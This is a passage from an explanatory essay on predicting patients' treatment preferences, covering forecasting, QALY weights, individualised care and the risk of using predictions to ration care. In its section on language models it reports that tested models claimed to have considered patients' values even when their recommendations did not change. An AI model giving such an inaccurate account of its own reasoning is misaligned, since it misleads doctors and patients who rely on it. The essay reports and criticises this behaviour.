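Suppose a region expects 1,000 older patients to become severely ill with lung disease next year, and 60% of such patients would want intensive care. Planners would forecast that 600 will want it. If the 60% is right, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30 either way. Planners don't need to know which patients will want intensive care, because one who unexpectedly refuses offsets another who unexpectedly accepts. But if doctors used the average to decide for each patient, all 1,000 would get intensive care, including about 400 who didn't want it.

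Forecasting requires good calibration but doesn't require accurate yes-or-no predictions. A model with a 50% cut-off might predict that all of these patients want intensive care, and a planner who counted those predictions would provide for 400 too many. Adding up calibrated probabilities gives the right total, even if the model can't tell one patient from another.

Errors that affect everyone's probability don't cancel out when preferences are averaged. For example, the weighted and unweighted Swiss estimates of how many older people want CPR differ by 66 people in every 1,000, about twice the variation due to chance. But group averages can stay stable for years while many individuals change their answers, as happened among older Americans. Survey data are therefore better suited to forecasting than to deciding for individuals.

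Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients want intensive care and 400 don't. If intensive care is the default and half of the 400 opt out, the other 200 get treatment they didn't want. If the default is no intensive care and half of the 600 ask for it, the other 300 miss out. The majority's choice is the better default here if both mistakes are equally bad, but it works only if patients can easily reject it. Patients who can't speak and have no family get the default whether or not they would have wanted it.

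### Preference misdiagnosis

Doctors can ask most patients what they want, but they often guess instead and never find out that they were wrong. Mulley and colleagues (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, call this a preference misdiagnosis. They imagine two women, Linda and Susan, who both have surgery for breast cancer. Linda did not have cancer. Someone had mixed up her biopsy results, and the hospital immediately opens an inquiry. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. After her mastectomy, she learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have chosen the same, but she tells no one, so nobody investigates.

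Doctors can be badly wrong about what patients want in general, as well as about what individual patients want. In research that Mulley and colleagues cite, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients considered keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

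An accurate average would correct these beliefs, but a doctor who then assumed that no patient minded losing her breast would be wrong about 7 in every 100. Mulley and colleagues therefore recommend using group data only for a provisional diagnosis of the patient's preference, like a doctor's first guess about an illness before the test results arrive. The doctor should then explain the options, watch how the patient reacts and revise the guess to work out what she would choose if she were fully informed. If she is well informed and makes a choice that fits her priorities, the doctor no longer needs to infer her preference.

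They also say that data on patients' priorities must come from people who are ill, and that hypothetical preferences would be "of dubious value". This objection applies to the surveys behind most demographic predictors, in which largely healthy people imagine being ill. Developers could respond by surveying more patients who are seriously ill but still have capacity.

Past treatment choices can mislead planners for a different reason, which is that many patients made them without understanding the options. In one American study, nearly 90% of patients having a procedure to widen a narrowed heart artery wrongly believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under usual care, compared with 38% of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences. A planner who relied on the usual-care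 rate would provide for 100 more operations per 1,000 women than informed patients would choose.

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Mulley and colleagues report that the local supply of services strongly influences what doctors recommend when they are unsure what patients want. If a region builds too many operating theatres because past demand was inflated, its doctors may keep recommending too much surgery, and next year's figures will seem to confirm the forecast. Planners should therefore check the forecast against what well-informed patients choose.

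### Predicting how patients will feel afterwards

A patient deciding about surgery may also want to know how people like her felt a year later. Researchers measure this with patient-reported outcomes, such as questionnaire answers about pain, mobility or satisfaction. Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict these outcomes. They regard a preference predictor as essentially the same kind of tool. They argue that if doctors know how a patient would rate her life after a treatment, the doctors can know whether she would want it.

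The models performed moderately well, with an average concordance index of 0.78 when taking each study's best result, where guessing scores 0.5. Their most useful input was usually how patients had rated their own health before treatment. Demographics rarely ranked among the ten most important inputs, although nearly all the studies included them. These rankings are further evidence that what people report about themselves is more useful than their age or sex, but many of the studies concerned joint surgery, so they provide little evidence about life support. Only six studies explicitly checked fairness, 24 checked calibration, and none examined whether the predictions changed clinical practice.

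Predicting an outcome is different from predicting a preference, because patients who expect the same outcome can choose differently. Two patients might both expect a knee replacement to reduce their pain from 7 to 3 out of 10 after months of rehabilitation. One might accept because she wants to hike again, and the other might refuse because she is caring for a sick husband. The prediction helps both of them decide but leaves the choice to them. The data are also incomplete, since people who refused surgery never report how they would have felt after it.

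### Whether language models respond to stated values

Doctors and patients now also ask language models about treatment. A model that ignored patients' values would give everyone with the same condition the same recommendation, so its default would determine their treatment. *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether models respond to patients' values, using two cases, a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. It presented each case either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". With four models, that made 104 trials. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Eight of the statements should have moved this rating in a particular direction.

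| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Moved in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |

Every model's output always said that the patient's values had been taken into account, even when the rating stayed the same or moved the wrong way. Doctors therefore can't rely on these statements. A better check is to reverse the patient's stated preference and see whether the rating changes to match, as in the tests suggested for a P4.

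The changes were 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, which is 13 to 27% of the maximum, not 3 to 7% as the paper says. Even a maximum of 4 is too high, because no model started at either end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 and could move only 2 points either way, so its average change was more than half of what was possible. The averages also include four statements that were not expected to affect how aggressive the treatment should be.

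It is also unclear how much the recommendations should have changed. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whether or not she prefers natural remedies. The experiment is a pilot, with only two cases, one run of each and ratings by the models themselves. Newer models may respond differently.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of decisions, reversing their meaning changed 23%, and rerunning the same case unchanged changed 3%. The models were therefore responding to the content of the sentences and not just the wording, though most decisions stayed the same even when the meaning was reversed.

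The study also compared 12 models with 25 American doctors. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option had more than 70% support. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times they were asked in at least half of the dilemmas. Four models seemed to give patient autonomy much less weight than the doctors did. If a hospital used one of those models for everyone, thousands of patients would get advice with the same slant. Doctors' slants differ, and a patient can ask for a second opinion.

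### How public preferences become weights

A health system with a fixed budget has to compare treatments for different people, such as a cancer drug and a hip operation. Many systems measure each treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health. A year in full health counts as 1, and death counts as 0.

The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, interviewers describe a state of health and ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If someone answers seven, that person's weight for the state is 0.7. As Espinoza explains in a doctoral thesis on differences between patients, researchers usually average the answers into a "tariff", a table with one weight for each state.

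Suppose a treatment costs £42,000 and gives a patient four extra years in a health state with a weight of 0.7. It produces 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 QALYs, at £15,000 each. If the health system could produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the same money would produce 2.1 QALYs for other patients. The treatment's net benefit is therefore 0.7 QALYs.

Health systems often use the general public's values because the public pays for the service and anyone might need it. Using the same weights for everyone also treats two people in the same condition alike. If patients set their own weights, someone could strengthen her claim to a cure by describing her condition as unbearable. Patients may also adapt to their conditions. A woman who has used a wheelchair for years might rate her life at 0.9, while the public rates it at 0.6. If planners used her rating, a treatment that restored her ability to walk would appear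 to achieve very little.

However, the public's weight puts her at a disadvantage if she needs treatment to stay alive, because ten more years of her life would count as 6 QALYs instead of 9. The difference arises partly because people who have never used a wheelchair imagine it as worse than she finds it. This disadvantage is the most serious objection to using public values, and US law bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Espinoza argues that choosing between the values of the public, of patients as a group and of each individual is a purely normative judgment, which data cannot settle.

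Critics also object to averaging. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer*, a review of how health systems assess value, says that "there is no average patient" and that treating everyone as average leaves some people worse off. In *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Ioannidis and Garber (2011) accept cost-effectiveness ratios for allocating a population's resources but find them less suitable for individual decisions. Two patients offered the same treatment may have different priorities, attitudes to risk and chances of benefit.

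These objections apply more strongly to treatment decisions than to funding decisions. A health system can pay for hip replacements without forcing anyone to have one. A QALY weight isn't a prediction of what someone would choose. The public might give severe disability a weight of 0.2, but many people in that state would still want antibiotics for pneumonia. Even a patient's own weights may be a poor guide to her choices. Espinoza cites a 1998 study in which the treatments that scored best on patients' own values often differed from the ones they chose.

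### What is lost by treating everyone alike

The expected value of individualised care (EVIC) measures the benefit lost when everyone gets the treatment that is best on average. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, define it as the difference between two averages:

EVIC = E[maxⱼ NBⱼ(θ)] − maxⱼ E[NBⱼ(θ)]

Here θ stands for a patient's preferences, j for a treatment, NB for the treatment's benefit minus its cost, and E for the average over all patients. The term before the minus sign is the average net benefit when each patient receives the treatment that is best for them. The term after it is the highest average net benefit that can be achieved by giving every patient the same treatment.

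Suppose 60 of 100 patients mainly want to avoid side effects and 40 mainly want to live longer. They can have surgery or regular monitoring, with these net benefits in QALYs:

| Patients | Surgery | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 who want to avoid side effects | 6 | 8 |
| 40 who want to live longer | 9 | 7 |
| Average of all 100 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Monitoring is better on average, so a uniform policy would give it to everyone, for an average benefit of 7.6 QALYs. If each patient got the treatment that suited her, the average would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4. The EVIC is the difference, 0.8 QALYs per patient, and all of it comes from the 40 patients who would each gain 2 QALYs by switching to surgery.

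Differences in preferences matter here only if they change which treatment is best. If the 40 patients also did better with monitoring, even by a small margin, the EVIC would be zero.

In the same example, a demographic model that identifies each kind of patient correctly 70% of the time would recover only a quarter of this value. It would reduce the number of patients who get the wrong treatment from 40 to 30, and each mistake loses 2 QALYs, so the average benefit would rise from 7.6 to 7.8. Asking the patients could achieve nearly all of the possible gain, so for people who can speak, a high EVIC is mainly a reason to spend more time talking to them.

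Basu and Meltzer applied the measure to 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. They estimated that choosing a cost-effective treatment for each man according to his preferences would be worth about $70 million a year, compared with only $0.7 million for identifying the treatment that was most cost-effective on average. The real gain would be smaller if doctors already took some patients' preferences into account, and Basu and Meltzer say future studies should allow for this.

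The $70 million also depends on doctors and patients considering cost. According to Espinoza, it falls to $0.9 million if they choose the treatment that gives the most health regardless of cost. For example, an insured patient might choose a treatment that gives her an extra 0.1 QALYs and costs $20,000 more. If a QALY is worth $50,000, her gain is worth $5,000, so the choice is a net loss of $15,000. Enough choices like this can cancel out the benefit of matching treatments to preferences.

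A health system may therefore have a good reason to refuse a treatment that some patients want. *Social value and individual choice* (Espinoza, Claxton and colleagues, 2017) compares refusing a treatment centrally with letting patients and doctors choose. Suppose a new drug is poor value on average. Refusing it loses 12 QALYs among patients for whom it would have been good value. Allowing free choice avoids that loss, but other patients also choose the drug, and the system loses 30 QALYs more by paying for their treatment than they gain from it. Refusal is then better by 18 QALYs, before counting the cost of enforcing it and the time doctors would spend discussing the choice. The paper adds that some systems value choice for its own sake and might accept a loss of health to preserve it.

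### When a predicted refusal saves money

Patients can challenge a health system that refuses a drug because it costs too much by disputing the price, the evidence or the budget. It is harder to challenge a hospital that withholds treatment because a model predicts that the patient would have refused it, since the decision appears to respect her wishes. An incapacitated patient can't contradict the prediction, and her family may not know that money influenced the decision.

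A hospital that receives a fixed payment for each admission saves money when a patient declines a long stay in intensive care, and her insurer may too. A hospital that earns a fee for each procedure has the opposite incentive, and might prefer a model that rarely predicts refusal. Savings are not always suspicious. Mulley and colleagues hope that health systems could give people what they want and also cut costs. They cite trials in which patients who were more involved in decisions used less healthcare, but those patients made their own choices rather than having a model predict them.

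A manager could use a model to save money without falsifying it. Raising the cut-off of the simplest Swiss model from 25% to 50% would deny CPR to some patients, mainly older women, and the manager could truthfully say that the change made the predictions more accurate. Switching to a survey question that almost everyone answers by refusing treatment, such as the Swiss one about permanent incapacity, could have an even larger effect.

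There is no evidence that any hospital, insurer or government has used a demographic preference predictor to ration care. The concern that one might is based on incentives and on what happened with a simpler kind of group decision during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Early in the pandemic, people in England reported that doctors were making "do not attempt CPR" decisions for whole groups. The government asked the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, to investigate. The commission's report, *Protect, respect, connect* (2021), drew on the experiences of more than 750 people. The commission found some good practice, but also people who had not been properly involved in the decision or did not know about it.

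*Blanket ‘do not resuscitate’ orders imposed on English care homes*, from the campaign group Right To Life UK, reports that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) review found 508 "do not resuscitate" (DNACPR) decisions since March 2020 that had not been agreed with the patient, a relative or a carer. Of the 2,048 social care providers that answered a survey, 119 (about 6%) felt that people in their care had been subject to blanket decisions, but these were impressions, not proven cases. The law firm Capsticks notes in *CQC report finds “a worrying picture” of DNACPR decision-making* (2021) that the review did not find a national blanket approach, but did find confusion and a sense that some providers felt under pressure to have these decisions in place.

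The regulator's interim report, announced in *CQC finds that combination of increasing pressures and rapidly developing guidance* (2020), had suggested that one cause may have been staff under extreme pressure confusing decisions about CPR with separate assessments of who should receive critical care.

These events didn't involve a preference predictor, so they don't show what effect one would have had. But they show that staff under pressure can rely on a judgment about a group instead of talking to each person. A predictor could have made this easier to defend. For example, a care home manager might have cited a survey in which most people of the residents' age refused CPR, even though many of the residents could have said what they wanted.

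### Keeping predictions out of budget decisions

A hospital that wants to use preference data for planning could adopt these rules:

1. **Give planners totals only.** They need to know that about 600 of 1,000 patients will want intensive care. They don't need anyone's name or individual probability. Very small groups should be left out of the figures, because a total for three patients can reveal what the model predicts for each.
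2. **Keep individual predictions from payers.** Contracts should bar insurers and finance staff from seeing them or using them to approve treatment, set payments or reward doctors.
3. **Ask patients who can answer.** A prediction should never be the basis for a do-not-resuscitate decision about someone who can discuss it.
4. **Separate the cut-off from the budget.** People with no responsibility for spending should set it, with patients and disabled people among them. The hospital should publish the cut-off and the reason for any change.
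5. **Be open about refusals based on cost.** If a treatment is too expensive, the health system should say so and allow appeals. It should not record the decision as the patient's preference.
6. **Disclose whether cost affects the model.** *The Value Sensitivity Gap* describes a proposed label for medical AI that would list values about allocating resources separately from values about the individual patient's care. A buyer could require this in the contract.
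7. **Compare decisions on busy and quiet days.** Patients don't become less willing to have intensive care because the unit is full. If predicted refusals lead to more decisions to withhold treatment when beds are scarce, and the patients are otherwise similar, staff are probably using the predictions to ration care.

The last check requires records of decisions as well as predictions, because a model's probabilities could stay the same all year while doctors acted on its predictions that patients would refuse treatment only when they needed a bed.
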